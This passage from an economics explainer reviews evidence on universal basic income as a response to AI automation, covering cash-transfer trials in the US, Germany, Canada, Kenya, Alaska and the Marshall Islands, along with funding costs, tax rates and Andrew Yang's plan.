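Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States ran four trials of a negative income tax. They enrolled about 8,600 families, mostly on low incomes, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Seattle and Denver, and in Gary, Indiana. The guaranteed incomes ranged from half the poverty line to about a third above it. Most families lost between 30 and 70 cents of the payment for each dollar they earned.

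The income effect and the substitution effect therefore both encouraged people to work less. If the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned, and one parent cut back and earned $2,000 less, the payment rose by $1,000, so the family's income fell by only $1,000.

This makes the negative income tax trials closer to a tax-funded UBI than the Finnish or OpenResearch trials were, since those left taxes on wages unchanged. But the negative income tax trials did not raise taxes on anyone with a higher income.

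The economist Gary Burtless estimated that men worked 7% less and women 17% less. The difference in hours may have been smaller than these percentages suggest, because many women worked part time. For example, 7% of a 40-hour week is 2.8 hours, and 17% of a 20-hour week is 3.4 hours. The analyst Jodie Allen warned that lower earnings might cancel out 50% to 60% of the payments to two-parent families. In the OpenResearch study, households gave up about 28 cents of income for each dollar they received.

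The true fall in work was probably smaller. Families got more money if they reported lower earnings, so some may have hidden income rather than worked less. Attrition was also high in some places, such as Gary, where 46% of the families had dropped out by the end, compared with 19% in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. And many wives in the 1970s earned a second income that the family could do without, which is less often true today.

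Most of the families expected payments for only three years. In Seattle and Denver, researchers promised 20 years of payments to 4% of the families, which could have shown how people respond to a nearly permanent income. But that was about 190 families, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Single Germans, most of them in work

The German trial, the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, tested a payment that a single person could just about live on. From mid-2021, recipients got €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a net income of between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. The lower income limit was slightly below the German poverty line. About 140,000 private donors provided the money, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*.

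More than two million people applied. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues sorted suitable applicants into groups of 32 similar people and drew two recipients from each at random (*Basic income and labor supply*, 2025). They compared 107 recipients with 1,580 controls, using employers' social security reports for everyone who agreed to share them. The table shows the average effects over the three years, with hours taken from surveys.

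| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | −0.3 points | −5.2 to +4.6 |
| Employed full time | −5.1 points | −10.4 to +0.2 |
| Employed part time | +3.0 points | −3.1 to +9.1 |
| Hours worked per week | −1.3 | −3.3 to +0.6 |
| Government revenue per recipient, per month | −€94 | −€225 to +€37 |

Bernhard and colleagues overstate their result when they write that nobody became unemployed because of the basic income. The OpenResearch trial's estimate, a fall of 4.1 percentage points, lies within the German confidence interval, so the two trials don't contradict each other. The German study had about a tenth as many recipients, and hours fell by about the same amount in both trials.

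The lost revenue comes to about 8 cents per euro paid out, roughly twice the American figure. German social insurance contributions alone take around 40% of most people's earnings, so the state loses more when someone works less. A revised version, *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (2026), still puts the loss at about 7.5 cents.

Recipients did not move to better jobs more often than the control group. They sent fewer applications, about 1.0 every six months compared with 1.5, and spent less time looking for other work, about 30 minutes a week compared with 54. Most recipients already had a job, so they may have felt less need to find a better-paid one.

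The effects on wellbeing were much clearer. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) combined mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction into one index. Recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than controls, so the average recipient did better than about 65% of the control group if the scores follow a bell curve. A March 2026 update added results from a survey 18 months after the payments ended, when the gap was still 0.36 standard deviations.

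This is puzzling because the gains in the OpenResearch trial faded after a year. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the money made a bigger difference to the Germans, who lived alone and could decide for themselves how to spend it. The American payments went to households averaging three people. Germany's health insurance and safety net may also have helped.

Savings could explain why the improvement lasted. Recipients reported saving a third of the money, which would come to €14,400 over three years, so many probably still had some of it 18 months later. The American recipients saved almost nothing. If savings are the reason, the German results don't show that a temporary payment changes people's lives permanently.

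The German result also bears on why recipients in Finland felt better. Most of the Germans had jobs and few benefit rules to escape, so relief from those rules can't explain much of their improvement. That makes extra income a more plausible explanation in Finland too. But the German evidence is self-reported, and participants knew whether they had got the money. Bohmann and colleagues checked for disappointment in the control group and doubt that it explains the gap between the groups.

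### When a whole community gets the money

A trial that scatters its recipients across a large city can't measure the effects of paying everyone there. Employers can easily replace 100 people who work less because of a payment, but if everyone in the city gets it, wages may have to rise, shops may raise their prices, and people may start to think differently about a neighbour who doesn't work.

In the 1970s, the Canadian experiment Mincome covered the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, which had about 10,000 residents. Any resident could apply for a guaranteed income that shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so only those with low incomes received money. Mincome also enrolled families in Winnipeg and other parts of Manitoba and randomly assigned them to different payments. The best-known employment results come from this randomised part. Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson, economists at the University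 of Manitoba, found that working hours fell by 1% among men, 3% among married women and 5% among unmarried women.

Work may have fallen further in Dauphin. The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated in 2017 that labour market participation dropped by about 11 percentage points, and that nearly a third of the drop came from living in a community where everyone was eligible. If so, trials with scattered recipients understate how much a universal payment would reduce work. But Dauphin was a single town without a randomised control group, and a bad harvest or a local employer's troubles could also have affected work there.

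The same problem affects the town's health results. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget used provincial health records to compare Dauphin's residents with similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. She found that hospital visits fell by 8.5%, with fewer admissions for mental illness. Governments had changed before the experiment ended, and the original researchers never published a final report.

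A trial in rural Kenya avoids the weakness of testing payments in a single town. The charity GiveDirectly pays about 20,000 people in 195 villages, and researchers compare them with people in 100 villages that get nothing. The researchers assigned whole villages at random, so they can measure how the payments affect local prices and wages. In some villages every adult gets about 75 cents a day for 12 years. In others, adults got the same daily amount for two years, or roughly the two-year total as a lump sum of about $500.

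After about two years, people promised 12 years of payments had received as much money as people promised two years, and the groups differed only in what they expected to receive later. Yet villages with the long promise gained more businesses and higher business revenue. Many recipients there pooled their payments in savings clubs, which let each member collect a larger sum in turn. The lump sums worked at least as well. People did not work less overall, but they moved from paid jobs into self-employment. The researchers found no clear rise in overall prices.

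So the promise of future payments matters, which is a reason to doubt that a three-year trial can show how people would treat a permanent income. The direction of the effect may differ in rich countries, though. Someone in a Kenyan village may need only a few hundred dollars to open a shop. An American accountant who loses her job to AI probably has a different problem, and starting a business would help her only if customers still wanted what she could offer.

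The Kenyan trial also provides some evidence on what happens when people suddenly lose income. Researchers surveyed 8,427 participants between April and June 2020, during the pandemic. Recipients were less likely to go hungry and were in better physical and mental health than people in the control villages. This supports the case for having payments in place before a crisis, but this one was short and people could expect to return to their work.

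### Payments with no end date

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 and has no plan to stop, so they can treat it as permanent income. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts the usual payment at around $2,000 per person, or $3,900 for an average household.

Because nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, researchers have no control group inside the state. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) estimated what would have happened without the dividend by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose labour markets resembled Alaska's before 1982. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, which implies an increase from about 10.6% to 12.4%.

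The lack of an effect on employment may be the result of two opposite effects cancelling out. Some people probably work less because they have more money, but everyone spends more in local shops and restaurants, which then hire staff. Jones and Marinescu find some support for this explanation, because employment did better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the world.

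A national UBI might not get the same boost. Alaska's dividend comes from oil wealth, so nobody in the state has to spend less for others to spend more. A tax-funded scheme takes money from some residents to give to others, so total spending rises by much less. The boost also depends on restaurants hiring people when they get busier. If they bought robots instead, the extra spending would create few jobs. With only one state to study, it is also hard to separate the dividend's effects from those of Alaska's oil boom and other changes in the 1980s.

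The Marshall Islands' scheme is national and has no announced end date, but the equal quarterly payments began only in November 2025, so it is too early to know whether they affect work or persuade people to stay in the country, which was one of the government's aims. The effect on migration will be hard to measure because Marshallese citizens can move freely to the United States, and a change in American wages could matter more than $800 a year. The payment was also cut when registrations jumped, which may affect how people respond, because a family cannot safely give up a job for an income that changes with the number of applicants.

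### The combination nobody has tried

People who propose a UBI as an answer to AI usually mean a permanent payment to everyone that is large enough to live on. The recipients would have to fund it through taxes on their income, spending or wealth, at a time when work was scarce. The table shows which of these conditions each scheme met.

| Scheme | Permanent | Enough to live on | Everyone in the area | Includes the taxes | Work is scarce |
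|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American negative income tax trials | No | In some groups | No | Partly, through withdrawal | No |
| Dauphin | No | No | Only those with low incomes | Partly, through withdrawal | No |
| German trial | No | Just about | No | No | No |
| Kenya, long-term villages | 12 years | Basic needs only | Yes, all adults | No | No |
| Alaska | Yes | No | Nearly | No | No |
| Marshall Islands | No end date | No | Nearly | No | No |

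In all the places marked "no" in the last column, human labour was still valuable, and somebody who worked more could usually produce or earn more. Not everyone could find a job, though. Rural Kenya has few formal jobs, and Dauphin had unemployed people.

Combining the effect of permanence from Alaska with the effect of a large payment from Germany works only if the two effects don't influence each other, and they probably do. Suppose people earn 100 in total and the state needs a 20% tax to pay for a UBI of 20. If the payments lead people to work 5% less, total earnings fall to 95 and the tax has to rise to 21.1%. If the tax itself reduces work by another 5%, the rate has to rise to 22.2%, which may reduce work again. A trial funded by donations doesn't raise taxes, so it can measure only the first drop in work.

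Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if a government scaled up the payments and taxed people to fund them, and they suggest larger pilots. A larger pilot could measure effects on local wages and prices, and could even include a tax on everyone in the region to pay for the scheme, if voters accepted it. But no government can fully convince the residents of a randomly chosen town that their payments will be permanent, and researchers can't make work scarce on purpose.

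### A town where nobody wants to hire

Suppose machines do all the work in a town of 1,000 adults, and no employer wants to hire anyone. Researchers give 500 residents €1,200 a month and use the other 500 as a control group. A year later, employment is 0% in both groups, so the estimated effect of the payment on employment is zero. The researchers could truthfully report that cash did not make people work less. But they would have learned nothing about how the money affects people's willingness to work, because nobody could get a job whether they wanted one or not.

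Now suppose that 50 jobs remain and many more people want them. Without the payments, each group would get 25. If recipients apply half as often as controls, employers hire about 17 recipients and 33 controls. Employment is then 3.4% among recipients and 6.6% among controls, so the payment appears to halve employment. But the town still has 50 people at work and has lost no output. More of the jobs have gone to people with no other income, which many residents might think a good result.

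In both versions, the usual headline figure would be useless or misleading. Researchers could still track people's health, how they spent their days, whether couples stayed together, whether residents trusted those who paid them, and what happened to rents. Most cash trials have measured some of these outcomes, but among people who had a job or could look for one.

Bohmann and colleagues think the mental health of recipients in the German trial probably improved partly because they kept working. They cite the psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and activity. The recipients had both a job and extra money, so their results don't show whether money would make up for losing a job.

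Jahoda had studied a place a little like the imaginary town, the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the textile factory closed around 1930 and left most families without a wage. She and her colleagues found that people borrowed fewer library books even though they had more time to read. But the villagers were also very poor and their benefits were running out, so the study could not separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income.

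Researchers could do so today in a town that has lost its main employer by giving some residents a generous income, offering others a public job that pays the same, and leaving a third group on ordinary benefits. Researchers have recently evaluated a job guarantee in Marienthal itself, and EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews the results alongside those of the German basic income trial. A direct comparison in one town would be a better test of Gene Sperling's claim that people need jobs as well as money. Even then, residents could move elsewhere for work, which they could not do if AI had taken most jobs everywhere.

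### A model that includes taxes and children

No trial can follow a funded UBI for several generations, so economists have tried to simulate one. In *Universal Basic Income*, Daruich and Fernández (2024) modelled an American economy in which the payments are permanent and recipients pay for them. They conclude that a UBI would make people much worse off on average, and that the harm would grow over time.

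People in the model become adults at 16 and decide whether to go to college. They choose how much to work and save, have one child at 28, retire at 64 and die by 80. Parents care about their child's future, so they spend money on the child's skills and give the child savings at 16. Wages depend on education, skill and luck, and people face a small risk of losing all earning power for a long time. They can borrow only within limits and at high interest rates.

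The UBI pays every adult $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, on top of existing benefits. At first it costs 18% of GDP. The government must balance its budget in every period, and in the main version it does so by raising taxes on wages.

Daruich and Fernández (2022) compare their model with real evidence in the manuscript version of *Universal Basic Income*. When people in the model win a lottery prize, their earnings fall by about $1.90 to $2.20 for every $100 won. Studies of real winners found falls of $2.34 in the United States and $1.31 in Sweden. When low-income parents in the model get extra money, their children's skills improve by amounts that mostly fit the research on tax credits.

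They add the parts of a national scheme one at a time to find out where the harm comes from. The last two columns show the change in welfare as the percentage change in lifetime consumption that people would consider equivalent.

| What the model includes | Hours worked | Adults | Their children or later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation gets the UBI, nobody pays | −9.6% | +27.3% | +8.4% |
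| One generation gets it and pays for it | −17.1% | −4.0% | −5.7% |
| Every generation gets it and pays, wages and interest rates fixed | −20.4% | −7.4% | −28.6% |
| The same, but wages and interest rates adjust | −21.3% | −6.0% | −22.3% |

The first row resembles most cash trials because the money comes from outside. People work somewhat less, but they are better off and spend more on their children. Those gains become losses once people have to pay for the UBI. In the bottom row, which shows the full result, someone who did not know which family they would be born into would give up about 22% of their consumption to live in the economy without a UBI.

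The taxes explain much of this. Before the UBI, the average worker in the model pays about 32.5 cents in tax on an extra dollar of wages. The UBI raises this by 28.6 cents at first and by another 6.1 cents over time, so a worker eventually keeps about a third of each extra dollar. People work less, save less and invest less in their children's skills, because a good education now brings a smaller reward. That reduces tax revenue, so the tax rate has to rise again. In the long run the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, shrinks by 27% and GDP by 20%.

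The UBI achieves some of what its supporters want. After-tax income inequality falls by half, and the quarter of adults with the lowest skills gain slightly on average. Children who receive no money from their parents become more likely to go to college. But only 26.5% of adults would be better off under the UBI.

The result depends heavily on two features of the model. If the capital stock could not shrink, for instance because foreign investors maintained it, current adults would gain 2.4% and later generations would lose only 4.2%. If children's skills did not depend on what parents spend, later generations would lose 12.6% instead of 22.3%. With both changes, their loss would almost disappear.

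The size of the loss also depends on how strongly people react to taxes and extra money. In the first row of the table, hours fall by 9.6%, about twice what one would expect from the OpenResearch results for a payment of this size. The larger fall is plausible, because a lifelong income may well affect work more than a three-year one. But when Daruich and Fernández assume that people adjust their hours less readily, the loss for later generations falls to 11.7%.

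The results also depend on which tax pays for the UBI. With a consumption tax, every generation gains on average, and those born in the long run gain 7.2%. They would gain twice as much if the government used the revenue from the same tax to cut taxes on wages instead. In the model, then, the gain comes from the change of tax, and the UBI reduces it. Some other economists' models find long-run gains from a UBI, but in those models parents do not invest in their children's skills.

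The calculation leaves out any effect on mental health, stigma or people's sense of security beyond what they can buy. Daruich and Fernández accept that a full evaluation would include these benefits. The benefits would have to be very large to offset a loss of 22%, but could be smaller to offset the 6% loss for current adults.

### What advanced AI would change in the model

Daruich and Fernández tested a riskier economy, in which 5%, 10% or 15% of jobs disappear over 24 years. Current adults' loss from a UBI is slightly smaller in that economy but stays close to 6%. For later generations, the loss grows to 30.7% when 15% of jobs disappear, because fewer people have wages to tax and those who do must pay more.

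This test applies only to a pessimistic form of the mild version of the argument from automation. The researchers raise productivity just enough to keep the lost jobs from reducing GDP, before accounting for changes in people's behaviour. The result is much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" automation, with job losses but no extra output. If AI made the country much richer, paying for a UBI could be considerably easier.

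A more basic assumption is that people and machines always need each other. The model uses a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *H*^(1−*α*)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is productivity, *K* is capital and *H* is human work, adjusted for skill. The constant *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If it is a third, workers get two-thirds of output however many machines there are, and doubling the number of machines raises both output and average wages by 26%.

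Advanced AI could break this link. If machines can do nearly everything people do, more machines may lower wages instead of raising them, and workers' share of income would fall. Suppose output is 100, wages are 67 and a UBI costs 18. A tax on wages would have to take 27% of them to pay for it. If AI then doubles output but workers get only 30% of it, total wages fall to 60. The tax would now have to take 30% of wages, although the same UBI costs only 9% of output. The government would have good reason to tax the other 140 at a higher rate instead, but the main version of the model does not allow this.

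Much of the harm in the model would also matter less. Machines could make up for the 21% fall in hours. Children become less productive when their parents spend less on their skills, but if AI made most skills worthless to employers, education would do little to raise wages with or without a UBI. The model's large losses for later generations depend on human work remaining valuable for decades.

The fall in capital could still be a problem. If people save less or investors expect heavy taxes, companies may build fewer data centres and robots. A UBI funded by taxes on capital would not draw on workers' wages, but it could discourage the investment needed to fund it. The size of that effect would depend on which profits the government taxed and whether companies could move them abroad.

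## What a basic income costs and who pays for it

Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying $12,000 a year to every American adult would cost about $3.0 trillion, which implies about 250 million adults. The federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Funding the whole UBI with new taxes would require 56% more federal revenue and leave the existing $1.99 trillion deficit in place.

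A payment at today's poverty line would cost more, because prices have risen since 2017, the year on which the $12,000 benchmark is based.

### Gross cost and net cost

Critics usually quote the gross cost, the total the state pays out. The economists Kearney and Mogstad's *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) estimates that $10,000 per adult would cost $2.5 trillion a year, well over half the federal budget at the time. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion, half of today's budget.

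Advocates prefer the net cost, which leaves out what recipients pay back in the taxes that fund the scheme. In the earlier example of three adults who earn 0, 30,000 and 150,000, the gross cost is 36,000 but the net cost is 18,000.

The net cost better measures how much money a UBI transfers between people. A UBI leaves nearly all labour and materials available for people to buy, whereas a $3 trillion army would use up a huge amount of them.

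The tax rate, however, depends on the gross cost. The three adults earn 180,000 between them, and the state needs 20% of that to pay out 36,000. Suppose instead that all three earn 60,000. Each gets 12,000 and pays 12,000 in tax, so nobody gains or loses and the net cost is zero. The tax rate is still 20%, and each of them keeps only 80 cents of an extra dollar. If they respond by working less, the scheme does economic damage despite its zero net cost. A negative income tax would have the same problem, since the two are equivalent.

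Hoynes and Rothstein see a political advantage in keeping the payment and the tax separate, because even high earners can then feel that they benefit. But they think predictions of how much people will work should be based on the combined effect of the two.

### The tax rate that balances the budget

A simple formula gives the tax rate a country would need. All amounts are yearly averages per adult:

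- *b* is the basic income.
- *g* is all other public spending, including existing benefits.
- *s* is what the state saves on benefits that the basic income replaces.
- *y* is taxable income, not counting the basic income itself.

The state spends *b* + *g* − *s* per adult, and a flat tax at rate *t* raises *t* × *y*. The budget balances when the two are equal, so

*t* = (*b* + *g* − *s*) / *y*

The table uses an assumed figure of 15,000 for other public spending. The last column shows what happens if people work less and taxable income falls by 5%.

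| | Tax rate if *y* = 60,000 | Tax rate if *y* = 57,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No basic income | 25% | 26.3% |
| 12,000 on top of existing benefits | 45% | 47.4% |
| 12,000, replacing benefits worth 3,000 | 40% | 42.1% |

The basic income adds 20 percentage points to the tax rate, or 15 if it replaces some benefits. Most countries would spread the increase over several taxes and charge high earners more, but the average increase would be the same.

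A 5% fall in taxable income is a realistic guess, because the OpenResearch results imply that a payment of this size would reduce hours worked by 4% to 5%. That fall adds more than two points to the tax rate. The higher tax may then discourage work further, which is one of the main reasons for the large losses in Daruich and Fernández's long-run model.

Automation could affect *y* much more. If AI moved a third of taxable income into profits that the tax did not cover, *y* would fall to 40,000 and the rate in the second row would have to rise to 67.5%. If the tax also covered those profits, the rate could stay at 45%. Growiec and colleagues therefore count a UBI funded by taxes on capital among the policies most likely to bring a lasting reduction in inequality.

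### An adequate payment, moderate taxes or extra help

Many supporters of a UBI want moderate taxes, a payment people can live on, and extra support for people with greater needs, but the state in the example cannot combine all three.

| Basic income | Existing benefits worth 3,000 per adult | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Kept | 45% |
| 12,000 | Replaced | 40% |
| 6,000 | Replaced | 30% |
| 3,000 | Kept | 30% |

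The average benefit of 3,000 a year per adult does not show who would lose. Suppose all the benefit money goes to one adult in five, who gets 15,000 a year because of a disability. If a basic income of 12,000 replaces the benefit, that person loses 3,000 a year. If the basic income is 6,000, the loss is 9,000.

The state could pay disabled people the missing 3,000 on top of a basic income of 12,000. That would cost an average of 600 per adult and raise the tax rate from 40% to 41%. Protecting people with greater needs is fairly cheap compared with paying everyone, but officials would still have to decide who is disabled, so the system would be less simple than many supporters hope.

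### What the United States could save on existing benefits

The main American transfer programmes cost about $2.3 trillion a year, by Hoynes and Rothstein's figures. Just under a third goes on Social Security pensions and nearly half on Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes. The others include food assistance, tax credits for workers and parents, and disability and unemployment insurance. If the government kept the first three programmes and ended all the others, the savings would pay for only about a fifth of the UBI.

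Abolishing the three large programmes as well would still leave a gap of about $700 billion, and it would hurt older people badly. The average household with a member over 65 gets $17,400 a year in Social Security, plus health cover worth $12,900. Hoynes and Rothstein calculate that the average older person would lose more than a third of this support, even if private insurers charged a fair price. A government could instead exclude people over 65 from the UBI, which would cut its cost by about a fifth.

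Excluding health insurance and adjusted for household size, existing benefits come to $12,600 a year per person in households with an older member, $8,000 in those with a disabled member, $2,200 in those with children and $500 in the rest. If the state shared the same money equally, much of it would go from older and disabled people to healthy adults without children, and from low earners to higher earners. A generous UBI funded by progressive taxes would instead move a great deal of money to the poor.

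The safety net also has a gap. A household without earnings, children, or older or disabled members gets only about $2,000 a year per person. Many graduates who cannot find a first job because of AI would be in this position. A UBI would help them a lot, but so would an unemployment benefit for people who have never worked, which would cost a tiny fraction of $3 trillion.

Simpler administration would save very little. *Mechanics of Replacing Benefit Systems with a Basic Income* (Browne and Immervoll, 2017) cites American evidence that administration takes 1–2% of the cost of a benefit without a means test, and can take four to five times as much for one with a means test. The programmes that a UBI could replace cost around $600 billion, so even at 10%, the top of that range, their administration would cost $60 billion. Running a $3 trillion UBI at 1–2% would itself cost $30 billion to $60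 billion.

### Replacing benefits in four European countries

Browne and Immervoll, economists at the OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries, simulated a switch to a basic income in Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Everyone below retirement age would get the payment, with a separate amount for children. It would replace unemployment benefits, social assistance, early retirement pensions, student grants and family benefits. Housing benefits would stay, and disabled people would keep any amount they now receive above the basic income.

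To help pay for this, people would lose their tax-free allowance, the first part of their income, and the basic income itself would be taxable. Browne and Immervoll calculated the payment that each country could afford without raising its tax rates. In the table, people count as poor if their household income is below half the national median, adjusted for household size.

| | Payment per adult, per month | Share of the poverty line for a single person | Poverty before | Poverty after |
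|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | 49% | 7% | 8% |
| France | €456 | 50% | 6% | 9% |
| Italy | €158 | 21% | 13% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | 33% | 10% | 15% |

None of the four countries could afford a basic income of more than half the poverty line, even with tax revenue rising by 10% of GDP in Finland, about 6% in France and the United Kingdom, and 2% in Italy. Poverty would rise in three of them. In the United Kingdom, 2% of people in working-age households would escape poverty, mostly people who now miss out on benefits, but 7% would fall into it.

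Early retirees would often lose money, because their pensions are much larger than the basic income. Many people on unemployment insurance would too, so a worker who loses a job to AI might get less from a basic income than from the insurance it replaced. Lone parents without earnings would lose the extra help they get now. Couples without children would often gain, because two single payments come to more than most countries now give a couple.

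The simulated rise in British poverty depends on reducing the payment to keep tax rates unchanged. The government could instead pay £317 a month, in line with existing minimum benefits, and raise all income tax rates by a quarter, so that a rate of 20% became 25%. The OECD's *Basic income as a policy option* (2017) finds that low-income groups would then break even on average and the richest fifth would lose. But £317 is only 45% of the poverty line, and revenue from income tax and social contributions would nearly double. Part of that extra revenue would be tax on the basic income itself, so the increase overstates how much more people would pay out of their earnings.

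The effect on incentives to work would depend on a person's family situation. The participation tax rate is the share of earnings a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits by taking a job. For a Finnish parent of two on an average wage, it would fall by 19 percentage points if the other parent had no job. It would rise by 14 points for someone on the same wage who had no children and a working partner. That person has no means-tested benefit to lose under the current rules, but would lose the tax-free allowance. The simulations use the rules of 2015 and assume that nobody changes how much they work.

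### Paying fewer people, or for less time

Browne and Immervoll discuss several ways to reduce the cost, including the economist Anthony Atkinson's proposal for a "participation income", paid to people who work, look for a job or do something else useful to society, such as caring for relatives. It would save much money only if the conditions excluded many people, which would make it more like an ordinary benefit.

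A government could also limit the number of payments each person receives over a lifetime, but someone whose occupation disappeared permanently would eventually run out. Or it could start with people who turn 18 in a given year and add the new 18-year-olds each year after that. Hardly any of them would lose an existing benefit, but a 45-year-old who loses a job to AI would never get a basic income. These designs suit a temporary or slow disruption better than a rapid and permanent one.

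### Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend

Andrew Yang's basic income plan in his 2020 presidential campaign was unusual because it specified both an amount and particular taxes. Every adult citizen would get $1,000 a month. Yang proposed to fund this mainly with a 10% value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that businesses pay at each stage of production and usually pass on in their prices.

People would have to choose between the dividend and four existing benefits, including food assistance and Supplemental Security Income, which goes to older and disabled people with little money. Social Security pensions were not among the four. Someone who got $900 a month from the four programmes would gain $100 a month by switching, but if the VAT raised all prices by 10%, the $1,000 would buy only what $909 used to buy. Someone who got $1,100 would probably keep the old benefits, and with prices 10%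 higher would be about $100 a month worse off unless the government raised the benefits in line with prices.

In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a tax think tank, Pomerleau estimated that the plan would fall far short of paying for itself. The table gives the estimates in billions of 2019 dollars a year.

| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
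| Payments to 236 million adult citizens | −2,800 |
| VAT of 10% | +952 |
| Social Security tax on all wages, without an upper limit | +129 |
| Carbon tax of $40 a ton | +124 |
| Tax on financial transactions | +78 |
| Higher tax on capital gains | +7 |
| Savings on existing benefits | +151 |
| Tax revenue lost because people work less | −124 |
| Shortfall | −1,482 |

Making people choose between the dividend and existing benefits would cover only about 5% of the plan's cost. Yang expected the dividend to stimulate the economy and bring in another $800 billion to $900 billion. Pomerleau thought it more likely that the economy would shrink by 3%, because the taxes would reduce what people gain from working. Even if Yang was right about growth, the plan would be about $500 billion a year short.

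Other estimates of VAT revenue vary, but none comes close to filling the gap. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *A 1% value-added tax* (2019) estimates that a 1% VAT with a rebate for households would raise $700 billion over ten years. At that rate, a 10% VAT would raise $700 billion a year, less than in the table, presumably in part because of the rebate. The Tax Foundation's newer *Introduce a 10 Percent Value-Added Tax* estimates about $1.3 trillion a year after allowing for a smaller economy. With that revenue and Yang's other taxes and savings unchanged, the plan would still be about $1 trillion short, and $12,000 now buys less than it did in 2019.

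Pomerleau suggests balancing the budget with a dividend of $750 a month and a VAT of 22%. If shops passed on the whole tax, the $750 would buy what $615 bought before. Adults who spent less than about $50,000 a year would get more from the dividend than they paid in VAT, so the scheme would help most people on low incomes, but it would not give them enough to live on.

### Whether higher prices would cancel the payment

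A tax-funded UBI mostly moves spending from some people to others, so it is unlikely to make sellers raise prices until $1,000 a month is worth nothing, as critics often claim. That could happen, as with Musk's cheques, if the government created the money before output rose. In the example of the three adults, the person who earned nothing gets 12,000 of a total income of 180,000, or a fifteenth. If all prices, wages and payments doubled, that person could still buy a fifteenth of everything on sale.

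Prices could still rise somewhat, because people with low incomes tend to spend more of an extra dollar than people with high incomes do. If the highest earner would have spent half of the $18,000 and the other two spend all of it, total spending rises by $9,000, or 5% of the three people's combined income. When workers and machines are idle, firms can meet much of this extra demand by producing more. Otherwise the central bank may have to raise interest rates to keep inflation down. Rents in cheap areas could also rise, but a tenant whose rent goes up by $100 a month still has $900 left from a $1,000 payment.

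The Kenyan trial gives this reply some support, because prices there did not clearly rise even though nobody paid extra tax, which should have made inflation more likely. But those villages could buy goods from their neighbours, and a whole country has less opportunity to do that.

A VAT that pays for a UBI will raise prices, probably once rather than year after year. *Raising Revenue with a Progressive Value-Added Tax*, which proposes combining the two, recommends adjusting means-tested programmes for the higher prices. It also recommends that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, let prices rise to reflect the tax. If the bank tried to prevent the one-time rise, businesses would have to pay the tax out of wages or profits and might cut jobs.

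The payment also has to keep up with prices. With inflation of 3% a year, a fixed $12,000 would buy after ten years what about $8,900 buys today. A government that raised the payment every year would need tax revenue to grow too, which normally happens when wages and prices rise together.

The objection is much stronger against a UBI that taxes do not fully cover. Adding Yang's shortfall of about $1.5 trillion to the 2026 deficit would bring it to roughly $3.5 trillion, well above the $2.77 trillion of 2021, when the government was paying for pandemic relief. Borrowing that much every year in an economy with 4% unemployment would probably push prices up or force the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates sharply.

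## Paying for it from the gains of AI

Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, the state will need money for a UBI just as its largest source of revenue shrinks. Many countries tax income from capital, such as profits and rents, at a lower rate than wages, so taxes on that income would replace only part of the lost revenue. In the European Union the average rates are about 37% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income.

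Suppose a country with those rates has a total income of 100, of which workers earn 52. It collects 28.6 in tax. If workers' share falls to 30 and total income stays the same, it collects 24.8.

Workers' share of income is already falling in the United States. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total the economy earns, in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

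Another official series also reached a record low, 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. AI can explain only the latest part of this fall. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that, according to Federal Reserve official Barr, the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

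### A larger economy with a larger deficit

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, built a model of the EU economy to find out whether growth from AI would relieve public budgets. In their main scenario it does not, for the following reasons:

1. Private firms and public services, such as schools and hospitals, both use people for some tasks and machines for others. At the start, machines do about 54% of private tasks and 22% of public ones.
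2. AI raises these shares by 5 and 2.5 percentage points. Each newly automated task initially costs 20% less.
3. The economy produces 12% more. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so workers' share of income falls by about 4.5 points.
4. People want more public services as they get richer, and the state provides them. Public services grow by 11%, so their share of the economy hardly changes.
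5. Tax revenue grows too, but more slowly than the economy, because most of the new income is capital income.

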